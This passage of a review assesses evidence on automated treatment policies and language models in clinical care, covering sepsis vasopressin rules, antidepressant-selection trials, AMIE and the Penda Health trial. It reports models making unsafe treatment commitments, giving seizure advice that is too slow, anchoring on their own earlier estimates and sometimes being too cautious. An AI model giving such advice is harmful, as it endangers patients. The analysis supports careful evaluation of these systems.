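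| Chance of agreement at each decision | Courses that match throughout, of 10,000 | Of these, from a one-in-ten subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 107 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 349 |

Old records are therefore most reliable for testing policies that barely differ from current practice, which are also the policies that can improve care the least. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) likewise reports that estimates of a policy's performance have larger errors as the policy moves away from what clinicians did. As a partial remedy, it tests adding information about what would have happened under the treatments patients did not get. This worked very well in a sepsis simulator when the added information was perfect, but perfect information is not available for real patients.

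The count of matching courses can also flatter the evidence, because some carry much more weight than others. Researchers check for this with the effective sample size:

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019), which uses the same statistics outside medicine, describes the effective sample size as the number of fully informative examples in the data. Ten courses of treatment with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one of them weighs ten times as much as each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 19² / 109, or about 3.3.

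Effective sample sizes in real studies can be lower than that. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that combines a language model with value estimates learned from records. On 500 patients not used in training, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried about two-thirds of the total weight. Lee and colleagues do not judge the policy by this number, partly because they also report an estimate from a different method, which fits a model to the records.

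Such methods predict the result of each choice directly, so they do not discard patients whose treatment differed from the policy being evaluated, but they must extrapolate to choices that clinicians rarely made. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that they still depend on the effective sample size.

### The AI Clinician and the policy of never treating

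The best-known dispute over these methods began in 2018, when Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a learned policy for giving fluids and blood-pressure drugs to patients with sepsis. Their evaluation on old records suggested it would do better than clinicians.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) applied weighted importance sampling to both the AI Clinician and a policy of giving no drugs. Both appeared better than the clinicians, and the no-drug policy looked especially good. Leaving sepsis untreated makes no clinical sense, so this result is a reason to doubt the evaluation method.

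*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how this can happen. Clinicians almost always treat critically ill patients, so hardly any of these patients match a policy of never treating, and their weights fall towards zero. The estimate then rests on people who were well enough to go without treatment and leaves out the sickest patients, who account for most of the deaths.

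*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) is the AI Clinician developers' reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues. It reports no sign that the policy favoured the least sick patients, but agrees that off-policy evaluation is a very difficult problem. The same problem can arise with off-protocol patients. If physicians nearly always intervene after three drugs have failed, old records can't show what would happen without intervention.

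### When to add vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues had more data than most earlier teams. They derived their rule in California, then tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table shows the results for the 10,217 patients, with medians in the last three rows.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
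| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours after shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score at that point (higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule. Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate passed 4 mmol/L, did worse than the clinicians. This suggests that a learned policy can capture something a simple threshold misses, but such thresholds also pick out very sick patients, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for how sick they were.

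The study does not prove that the rule saves lives, because no patients were assigned to be treated according to it. The data left out the source of each infection and how soon a team treated that source, for instance by draining an abscess. Teams that add vasopressin early may also drain abscesses early, and the early draining could account for any benefit.

Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. Their E-value of 1.46 means that a factor could explain the whole association if it was linked by a ratio of at least 1.46 both to following the rule and to the risk of death. The usual formula is R + √(R(R − 1)). For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, R is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the odds ratio. Here R is 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so a fairly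 weak hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly be that strong a factor.

The finding also depended on the team's choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted each part of the reward equally. With the discount factor γ at 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1. Few patients had been treated exactly as the rule advised. Among the 2,362 for whom both the rule and the clinicians chose vasopressin, the timing matched to the hour in only 14%.

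Earlier randomized trials give mixed support for a rule that starts vasopressin sooner. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that neither of two large trials, VASST and VANISH, found that the drug reduced deaths overall. In VASST, which had 778 patients, those with less severe shock did seem to benefit, with 35.8% of those given vasopressin dying within 90 days compared with 46.1% of those given norepinephrine alone. But a benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence when the trial found no benefit overall.

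Specialists have been cautious. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a Society of Critical Care Medicine commentary on another set of records, argues that the severity of shock matters more to the outcome than any cutoff in hours. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the California study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

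The VASSPR trial will test part of the idea. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes how hospitals switch, in random order, between adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until it reaches 0.4. Clinicians can depart from the assigned threshold when a patient needs something else.

If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support giving vasopressin earlier, but it would not show that the learned rule is worth having. A rule that gives vasopressin to 87% of patients may do little better than a simple instruction to start it early in almost everyone. A trial would have to compare the rule directly with that instruction.

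The team plans to use its model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Researchers have also studied reinforcement learning prospectively for lower-stakes decisions. The REINFORCE trial used it to tailor messages about taking medication, and a poorly chosen message does much less harm than a wrong drug in intensive care.

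### Trials of software that selects antidepressants

Software for choosing antidepressants has reached randomized trials, but the systems so far predict how a patient will do on each drug and do not plan a whole sequence of treatments. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested one of these systems in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*. Several of the investigators were employees or shareholders of Aifred Health, the company that made it. The company trained the system's model on data from 9,042 patients in earlier studies to estimate the chance of remission on eight antidepressants and two combinations. For advice on dosing and later changes, the system uses separate fixed rules based on a Canadian guideline.

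The trial randomized clinicians instead of patients. After up to 12 weeks, 12 of the 42 patients (28.6%) whose clinicians had the software were in remission, compared with none of the 19 whose clinicians had only questionnaire results and guideline training. Funding problems ended the trial early. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of the comparison group, or roughly two patients, to reach remission. If two had, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p of about 0.19).

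Patients could join if they needed to start or change treatment, so some had probably had an earlier drug fail. Most had recurrent depression. The main results do not separate patients with an earlier treatment failure from the rest, and 61 people would be too few to do so reliably. The model made only an initial prediction, so it "could not adapt to treatment failure", as Benrimoh and colleagues write. Clinicians looked at its predictions in 67% of first visits, 7% of second visits, and almost never after that. If the software helped patients whose first drug in the trial failed, the fixed rules and regular questionnaires are a more likely reason than the model's predictions.

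*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of a tool called PETRUSHKA. The tool combines predictions with the patient's own view of which side effects would be worst, then lists three antidepressants for the patient and clinician to discuss. The trial randomized 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to PETRUSHKA or usual care. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group also had milder symptoms, by about two points on a 27-point questionnaire, but these scores covered fewer than half of the people randomized. Cipriani and colleagues say the missing data and lack of blinding limit the results.

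PETRUSHKA excluded most patients whose first treatment had failed. Its entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), shows that the study excluded anyone who had already had adequate trials of two antidepressants in the same episode or had taken an antidepressant in the previous four weeks. A patient with one earlier failure could therefore join after four weeks off antidepressants, but not when switching directly from the failed drug to another.

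It is also unclear how much the predictions helped. Gregory Simon, in an editorial that Gratzer (2026) quotes in *From the Editor*, credits the use of patient preferences with an important benefit at little risk, and asking patients which side effects they most want to avoid doesn't require a learned model. The tool also did better in primary care than in psychiatric clinics, which tend to see more patients whose earlier treatments have failed.

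### Randomizing the second and third choices

A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) can provide the missing evidence by randomizing patients again each time a treatment fails. Patients who don't improve on the first drug might have an equal chance of switching to another drug or adding one. If that fails too, they are randomized between two further options.

Randomizing patients at each step removes confounding by indication, since the physician's judgment no longer determines who gets the stronger treatment. It also helps with off-policy evaluation, because the investigators set the treatment probabilities and don't have to estimate them. With two equally likely options at each of two steps, one patient in four receives the treatments that a given policy would have chosen at both steps. STAR*D came close to this design, but it let patients rule out options before they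 were randomized.

Small sample sizes are still a problem at the later steps. Suppose 2,000 people start a SMART, half of those at each step need another treatment, and nobody drops out. The table gives the smallest difference in remission rates that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting if 30% of patients on the weaker treatment reach remission.

| | Patients per treatment | Detectable difference, all patients | Detectable difference, one-in-ten subgroup |
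|---|---|---|---|
| Second treatment | 500 | 8 points | 27 points |
| Third treatment | 250 | 12 points | 37 points |

Few antidepressants differ by close to 27 points, so even from a large SMART, researchers would learn little about subgroups such as patients with kidney disease. They could pool patients from several trials with the same design, though this takes years and a lot of coordination.

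Pooled health records are quicker and much larger. In the ten-decision example above, finding 100 fully matching courses from the one-in-ten subgroup would take about a million records, which is a realistic number. To build PETRUSHKA, Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025, *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*) started from an English database that included more than 1.5 million patients with depressive disorders.

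But a bigger database does not remove confounding. With a million patients in the same proportions as the invented table, the stronger drug would still be associated with nearly twice as many deaths, and the estimate would only look more certain. Records can also have flaws that more patients would not fix. Ostinelli and colleagues could not use the English database for side effects because the reporting was inaccurate and incomplete.

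The researchers used the records of 187,757 people taking fluoxetine to estimate how a patient with certain characteristics would do on that drug. They then used 130 randomized trials with about 40,000 participants to estimate how much better or worse such a patient would do on each of the other drugs. For example, if a patient's predicted symptom score is 12 on fluoxetine and the estimated score on another drug is 2 points lower, the prediction for that drug is 10. Because the comparison between drugs comes from randomized trials, physicians' prescribing habits do not distort it.

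The same approach could work for second and third treatments, but the trials would have to include people whose earlier treatment had failed, and many antidepressant trials do not. SMARTs could compare treatments in these people, and pooled records could provide the baseline risks for people with kidney disease or several failed drugs. Until those data are available, a learned policy could report how many comparable patients support each recommendation and refer the case to a physician when there are too few.

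## Language models on atypical and changing cases

Language models are an obvious candidate for patients when there are too few records of comparable patients. They draw on a very large body of text, so they don't need a branch written for the case or a group of similar past patients. A model given a note about a frail woman with kidney disease whose second antidepressant has failed can combine material on frailty, kidney function and antidepressants into one answer. That answer is hard to test because experts often disagree about how to treat such a patient.

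A language model can make several kinds of error when a man's seizures get worse on a new drug. It might recommend a drug that doesn't suit his seizure type because it lacks the relevant knowledge. It might have the right facts but fail to revise last month's estimate that the new drug would probably work. Or it might correctly conclude that the drug is failing but tell him to mention it at his next appointment, when he needs help sooner. Access to guidelines can supply missing knowledge, but it may not correct an outdated estimate or make the advice more urgent. Most comparisons with physicians combine these errors in a single rating.

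### Comparisons with physicians

The most favourable evidence comes from Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that talks to patients by text. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played the patients and went through each case twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The cases changed between visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. Specialists rated the management plans, also without knowing who had written them.

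AMIE has two parts, both built on Google's Gemini models. The first talks to the patient and keeps a running summary, a list of likely diagnoses and the current plan from visit to visit. The second writes the plan by searching a library of 627 guidelines, reading about six in full, drafting four plans and merging them into one with citations. The physicians could consult the same library.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is AMIE's and the second is the physicians'.

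| Share of plans with a favourable rating | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 88% and 74% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Treatment appropriate | No significant difference | 85% and 71% | No significant difference |
| Treatment in line with guidelines | 89% and 75% | 91% and 76% | 93% and 81% |
| Treatment precise enough | 94% and 67% | 90% and 70% | 91% and 70% |

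Physicians did not score significantly higher than AMIE on any measure. When specialists and actors compared the two on particular skills, such as adjusting the plan over time, they rated them equal about half the time. They rated AMIE higher in a median of 42% of comparisons and physicians higher in 8%. AMIE also did better on difficult multiple-choice questions about drugs, answering 57.9% correctly against the physicians' 47.8% when both could look up the answers, but neither score is high enough to rely on for prescribing.

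These results are weaker evidence about failed treatment than the three-visit design suggests. Some patients presumably had not improved when they returned, but the main results do not separate them from the rest. Each case was also built around two guidelines and had a reference plan that followed them, so the guidelines always included a next step. AMIE's most consistent advantages were in following guidelines and giving exact instructions, which matter most for patients whose care follows a standard protocol. Palepu and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. The guidelines were also British, while the physicians worked in Canada and India.

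Later AMIE studies are consistent with a smaller advantage over physicians in treatment than in diagnosis. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a pilot with actors and automated scoring. With sound and video, AMIE scored 97.5% for diagnosis and the physicians 76.2%. For treatment and management, AMIE scored 62.5% and the physicians 67.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) involved real patients with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice. AMIE's management plans were similar in overall quality to the physicians', even though it had no access to health records. This is a good result for a first assessment, but the study did not follow patients through a change of treatment.

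### A randomized trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language model by measuring patient outcomes, which ratings of plans do not measure. They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, so the comparison was not with physicians. For half of the officers, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the notes during each consultation and displayed suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal. The officers could ignore the suggestions.

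The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

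The raw figures slightly favour the officers without the model, but the adjusted figures favour those with it, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The model group made up 73% of patients at one clinic and only 13% at another. If failures were more common at clinics where the model group was large, the raw comparison would make the model look worse than it was.

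The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, an expert panel was more likely to rate the recorded treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the model (odds ratio 1.71). Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases, so the trial can't show what would have happened if the software had acted alone.

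Treatment failed in 196 patients in the trial, but Agweyu and colleagues did not measure whether the model improved the choice of what to do next, so the trial does not show whether the model helps in managing off-protocol patients. About 60% of all the patients had a fever or an infection. Most of these illnesses are short, so treating them differs from treating a patient whose third blood-pressure drug has failed.

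### Difficult published cases

Published case reports are a useful source of unusual patients because journals have little reason to print routine cases. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models released by April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They used 419 case reports of advanced or recurrent colorectal cancer and 1,586 questions that software generated from American cancer guidelines.

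None of the nine models gave the correct answer in 66.4% of the published cases, compared with 35.7% of the guideline questions. This gap does not necessarily show that models do worse on unusual patients, because the two figures measure different things. In the published cases, the "correct" answer was the treatment the physician had given, which was often experimental or a last resort. Another oncologist might have chosen differently, and no oncologists took the test for comparison.

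The scoring was also strict. It compared the model's list of drugs with the physician's using the F1 score, which is twice the number of matching drugs divided by the total number on the two lists. If the physician gave drugs A and B and the model recommended A and C, the score is 2 × 1 / 4, or 0.5. A correct answer needed at least 0.67, so this answer would count as only partly right, even if C was a reasonable alternative to B. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the case results as a test of guideline knowledge.

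Their guideline questions show more about the kinds of mistake models make. The models did worst when they had to work out which part of a guideline applied before choosing an option from it. In 3% to 9% of questions, a model's written reasoning contained the right next step but its final answer was different, so the error did not come from missing knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall. One such commitment was choosing a treatment when the right answer was to ask for missing information. That mistake is especially likely to hurt a patient whose treatment seems to have failed, because the missing information may be that they haven't been taking the tablets.

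Zhang and colleagues conclude that more training data won't close the gap, and that closing it probably requires a different system design in which a human takes over when the model reaches its limits. Their results don't establish this. When nine different models all miss a question, the question itself may be faulty, and testing one group of models at one time can't show how later models will perform.

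Other large tests leave out the patient's treatment history. One, *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), checked whether nine models would recommend a cancer drug despite a mutation known to make the tumour resistant to it. They did so 21.8% of the time, though the rate depended heavily on which reference database defined resistance. No clinicians answered the same cases, so it is unclear whether 21.8% is a bad result.

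*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 mental-health recommendations from 41 models. Its depression case describes four months of low mood and difficulty at work but no earlier treatment. When the question asked about a particular kind of treatment, such as medication, models more often suggested options they had rated as unsuitable in a separate task, usually with conditions attached. People whose first drug has failed tend to ask which drug to try next, and that wording may lead a model to make a poor suggestion.

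The AMIE and Penda studies included clinicians but used older models, while Zhang and colleagues tested newer models without clinicians. None of these studies compared a current leading model with physicians on patients selected because their first treatment had failed.

### Revising an earlier estimate

When a patient doesn't respond to a drug, the earlier judgement that it would work was wrong. Software that follows patients for months will often store its own assessments and include them in the input at the next review. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested how these stored assessments affect the new estimate.

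The study used intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. Of the 2,000 patients, 1,000 later needed a ventilator through a breathing tube, and the other 1,000, matched on age, sex and type of unit, did not. The records gave up to four snapshots per patient, taken 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission. At each snapshot, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator in the next 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

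Most of these experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Seeing the earlier assessment raised the model's estimate by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The new estimate was further from the truth in 46.2% of snapshots and closer in 30.3%, and the average error grew by 3.6 points. The researchers found a similar result when they repeated the test with another 2,000 patients and a different outcome, the need for drugs to raise blood pressure.

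The upward drift may explain part of this. At least half of the snapshots came from patients who never needed a ventilator, so raising every estimate would worsen more of them than it improved. The model was also poor at the task to begin with. It barely distinguished the two groups, scoring 0.545 where 0.5 is chance. Its average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

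A second experiment, by Zeng and Zhang, avoids the problem of drift by keeping the patient's data the same and changing only the risk that the model had supposedly estimated last time. When they raised that number from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26.2 points on average. The average error was 59 points when the stated number pointed the wrong way, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way.

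One rough way to read the 26 points is to treat the new estimate as a weighted average of the current evidence and the old number. A change of 80 points in the old number moved the result by 26, so the old number carried about a third of the weight:

new estimate = 0.67 × estimate from current evidence + 0.33 × previous estimate

Suppose the current evidence alone indicates a 50% chance that a patient's treatment is failing. The model's estimate would be about 37% if the previous estimate was 10%, and about 63% if it was 90%. A program that changes treatment when the estimate exceeds 50% would therefore treat two otherwise identical patients differently.

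If each answer became the next "previous estimate" and the evidence stayed the same, the error would shrink by about two-thirds at every review. Starting from 90%, the estimates would be roughly 63%, 54% and 51%. The error would be almost gone within a day in intensive care with reviews every six hours, but it could affect decisions for two or three months in depression care with reviews every four weeks. This assumes that the weights stay the same between reviews, which Zeng and Zhang did not test, and that they also apply to depression. When they repeated the experiment with the need for blood-pressure drugs as the outcome, the shift was similar, at 24.5 points, but those patients were also in intensive care.

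Some reliance on an earlier estimate can be sensible, since a physician's note from last year may reflect an examination that nobody has repeated. It had little justification in this experiment, because each snapshot already summarized all the measurements since admission and the supplied number came with no reasons. Models might also rely too much on conclusions that come from someone else. *From Mutation to Medication* reports that models follow a conclusion attributed to them almost regardless of whether they produced it. A mistaken "treatment-resistant" label in an old record could have a similar effect, though neither study tested this.

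### When the evidence is that nothing has changed

Zeng and Zhang also did the reverse, keeping the previous estimate the same while changing the patient's breathing rate, oxygen level and need for extra oxygen. Qwen3-8B's new estimate usually moved in the right direction, and moved further when the change was larger.

| Change in the readings | Average change in estimated risk if worse | Average change if better |
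|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Bad news changed the models' estimates more than equally good news did, partly because an estimate of 20% has more room to rise than to fall. After adjustment for this, good news had slightly more effect when the changes were subtle, but bad news still had more effect when they were moderate or strong. A system with this bias would quickly detect that a patient was getting worse. But it might be slow to detect that a treatment had started to work, and so might step up treatment for someone who was already improving.

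Many non-responders get neither worse nor better. A patient may start an antidepressant with a symptom score of 22 and still score 22 eight weeks later. After an adequate trial, that lack of change is the evidence that the drug has failed. In the experiment, repeating the old readings left the estimate unchanged 97% of the time. That is appropriate for a patient in intensive care six hours later, but it would be a mistake for the depressed patient, whose unchanged score means something different at week eight than at week one. A written rule handles this easily because it counts the weeks, but a language model may need to be told how many have passed.

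An evaluation can easily miss a prescribing system's failures at visits where treatment changes. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tested a prescribing method that can also decline to answer. In one group of patients, physicians left the drugs unchanged at 85.1% of later visits, so a program that copied the last prescription would match them 85.1% of the time but be wrong at every visit where treatment changed. At the visits where treatment changed, the tested method matched the physician's choice in 39.0% of cases in this group and 55.6% in a second group. These figures are for exact match at three, which by convention gives credit if any of the top three suggestions is right.

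Few of these patients were doing badly. In the first group, 92% of the later visits with a recorded seizure frequency showed an improvement, and only about 30 did not. The researchers say a proper test on drug-resistant patients would need longer follow-up and outcomes from several drug trials.

### Attempts to correct the estimates

Zeng and Zhang tested two prompts meant to make Qwen3-8B rely less on its earlier estimate. In one, they told the model to assess the current data before looking at the earlier estimate. In the other, they warned it that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date. Each prompt reduced the earlier estimate's influence by a little over one point, but neither made the new estimates more accurate. With the warning, the average error rose slightly.

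A check outside the model worked better. A simple rule counted how many of seven breathing measurements had improved or worsened since the last snapshot. It kept the revised estimate only if the net change was at least two measurements in the same direction as the revision, and otherwise used the estimate made without the earlier answer. Of the revisions that the rule kept and that changed accuracy, 46.9% made the estimate less accurate, compared with 60.4% without the rule. But the rule kept the revised estimate for only 5.6% of snapshots, and those estimates were no more accurate on average than ones made without the earlier answer.

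Leaving out the earlier estimate would have been simpler for this task. But in long-term care, that could lose useful information, such as why a clinician chose a low dose. A system could keep the recorded facts and reasons while leaving out its own past predictions, but the study did not test this.

Zeng and Zhang tested only eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, well below the most capable systems. The leading commercial models might do much better, but the study did not test them. The 26-point result comes from Qwen3-8B alone, though an earlier assessment increased the average error in all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Larger models were not always better. Among estimates whose accuracy changed, the share that became less accurate fell from 60.4% to 56.9% between the small and large Qwen models and from 58.2% to 53.2% between two Mistral models, but rose from 56.5% to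 57.7% between two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model.

The models also predicted an event rather than choosing a treatment. A prediction that is 10 points too high may lead to the same prescription as an accurate one. Physicians have trouble revising an early diagnosis too. Zeng and Zhang cite a 2026 study by Sheppert and colleagues that found more of this anchoring in language models than in physicians. But that study used short written cases with fixed answers, and Zeng and Zhang's own experiments included no physicians.

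### Altered questions

Another way to test whether a model relies on a usual answer is to remove that answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "None of the above" became the correct choice, then answer their own altered questions. For example, a question about the first drug for septic shock might no longer list norepinephrine, so a model that picks the most familiar-looking drug will get it wrong.

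Scores run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, GPT-5.1 0.20, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.71. These are low for models that do very well on ordinary medical exams, but the samples were small, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21. The questions covered finance and general reasoning as well as medicine, and a model could score badly because it had rewritten the question badly.

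The test only loosely resembles the care of real patients. When norepinephrine fails, a clinician must not only reject the listed options but also find a treatment that works. Still, the test is a reason to distrust ordinary exam scores as a guide to off-protocol care, because the usual answer is nearly always correct on those exams.

Mancoridis and Hitzig mainly asked whether a model can check its own work. They compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated mistakes from a set of 215 that physicians had confirmed in AI medical conversations. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. This pattern appeared across models but not within any one model, and it was no longer statistically significant when one of the twelve consistency tests was removed. The result is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes, but it suggests that a model's approval of its own advice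 should not count as an independent check.

### Advice that is right but too slow

One of the 215 mistakes involves a patient whose treatment may have just failed. After a recent switch of medication, the patient went from about one seizure a month to one or two a week, with loss of consciousness and hours of confusion afterwards.

The model's reply described the increase in seizures as a "red flag". It advised the patient to contact their neurologist "today or tomorrow" about drug levels and adjustments, and to call emergency services if a seizure lasted more than five minutes or seizures came one after another. The reviewing clinicians counted this advice as a mistake because seizures had become four to eight times as frequent and the patient needed to reach the neurologist or an emergency department the same day.

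The reply came close to being correct, since "today or tomorrow" includes the right answer. The description of the mistake also quotes the phrase "within the next few days", which is not in the published extract of the reply. Mancoridis and Hitzig do not name the model that produced the reply. The example is useful mainly because the rest of the reply was sound. It identified that the seizures were worse, connected them to the medication and sent the patient to the right specialist, so it would probably have received full marks on a test of medical knowledge.

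A second case has the same weakness. A patient with heart disease reported occasional chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The reply said the symptoms fitted anxiety and advised emergency care for new or severe chest pain, but it did not acknowledge that the tightness itself could be a heart symptom. The reviewers wanted the safety advice first.

These two mistakes were selected, so they don't show how often models respond too slowly. Palepu and colleagues cite research in which language models made the opposite mistake and were too cautious in high-stakes situations. A system that sent every patient with a seizure to hospital would soon lose the trust of patients and staff.

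Fixed rules suit the clearest cases. For example, a program could require same-day contact whenever a patient's seizures have at least doubled since a change of drug, whatever the language model recommends. The doubling is an invented threshold, and an epilepsy specialist would have to choose the real one. The language model would still have to turn phrases like "once or twice a week" into a value the rule can use, because the patient is unlikely to report a seizure rate in numbers.

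## How a system decides to hand a case to a physician

A rule that requires same-day contact when seizures double only identifies a patient whom the software should not treat alone. This is usually easier than choosing the patient's next drug. An automated system can therefore be safe without having a treatment for every off-protocol patient, as long as it identifies these patients and a physician takes them on. Methods for identifying them range from a written list of exclusions to a model that predicts when a physician would do better.

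### Lists of excluded patients

The simplest method is to list the conditions under which the software must hand a patient to a physician. For a blood-pressure program, these might include pregnancy, advanced kidney disease and the failure of three drugs. Anyone can read the list, and it applies in the same way regardless of how much confidence the software assigns to its recommendation.

But a list covers only the exceptions that its writers thought of and that someone recorded. A long list also sends many patients to a physician. If the list contained the five invented exceptions described earlier, each affecting 10% of patients, the system would hand over the 35% to 41% who have at least one. The software could have treated many of them safely.

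### The threshold rule

Most other methods rely on a number, such as the estimated probability that the software's decision is wrong. Call this probability p, the harm of a wrong decision H, and the cost of a handover C, which covers the physician's time and the patient's wait. If the software keeps the case, the expected harm is p × H. If it hands the case over, the cost is C. It should therefore hand over when

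p × H > C, which is the same as p > C / H

If a wrong decision would do a harm of 100 and sending the case to a physician has a cost of 5, the threshold is a 5% risk of a wrong decision. A patient with an 8% risk goes to a physician because the expected harm of 8 exceeds the cost of 5, while a patient with a 2% risk stays with the software. If the harm were only 20, the threshold would rise to 25%. The same program may therefore need a much lower threshold for starting spironolactone than for raising a dose of amlodipine.

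Now suppose the software estimates a 3% risk for an off-protocol patient whose true risk is 15%. The rule for handing over cases is correct, but because the estimate is too low, the software keeps the case. The expected harm is 15, three times the burden of a handover. For 100 such patients, the expected harm is 1,500, compared with a burden of 500 for handing them all over.

The usual check on such estimates, calibration, can miss this. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with an estimated risk of 3%, about 3% of its decisions are wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients have that estimate. Fifty are off-protocol with a true risk of 15%, and the other 950 have a true risk of about 2.4%. The expected number of wrong decisions is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30, or 3%. The model passes the check, even though its estimate for the off-protocol patients is one-fifth of their true risk.

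A system may underestimate its own uncertainty. In *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Sarah Verboom says that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. An outdated assessment can also distort the estimate, since Zeng and Zhang found that a language model's new estimate moved towards its previous one.

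### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single recommendation with a set of options and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. A developer might want the right drug to be in the set for 90% of patients. To do this, the developer scores past patients who played no part in training the model. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right drug, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 patients, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. For a new patient, the set includes every drug whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

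If the cutoff is 0.8, the set includes every drug with a probability of at least 20%. For a patient whose four possible drugs have probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, the set contains two drugs. A cautious program would hand this case to a physician because it can't narrow the choice to one drug. If the probabilities were 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%, the set would contain only one, and the program could prescribe it.

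The guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same population as the 99, and even then it holds only on average. Suppose the set includes the right drug for 97.5% of on-protocol patients, who make up 80% of the total, but for only 60% of the off-protocol patients who make up the rest. The average is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 78% + 12% = 90%

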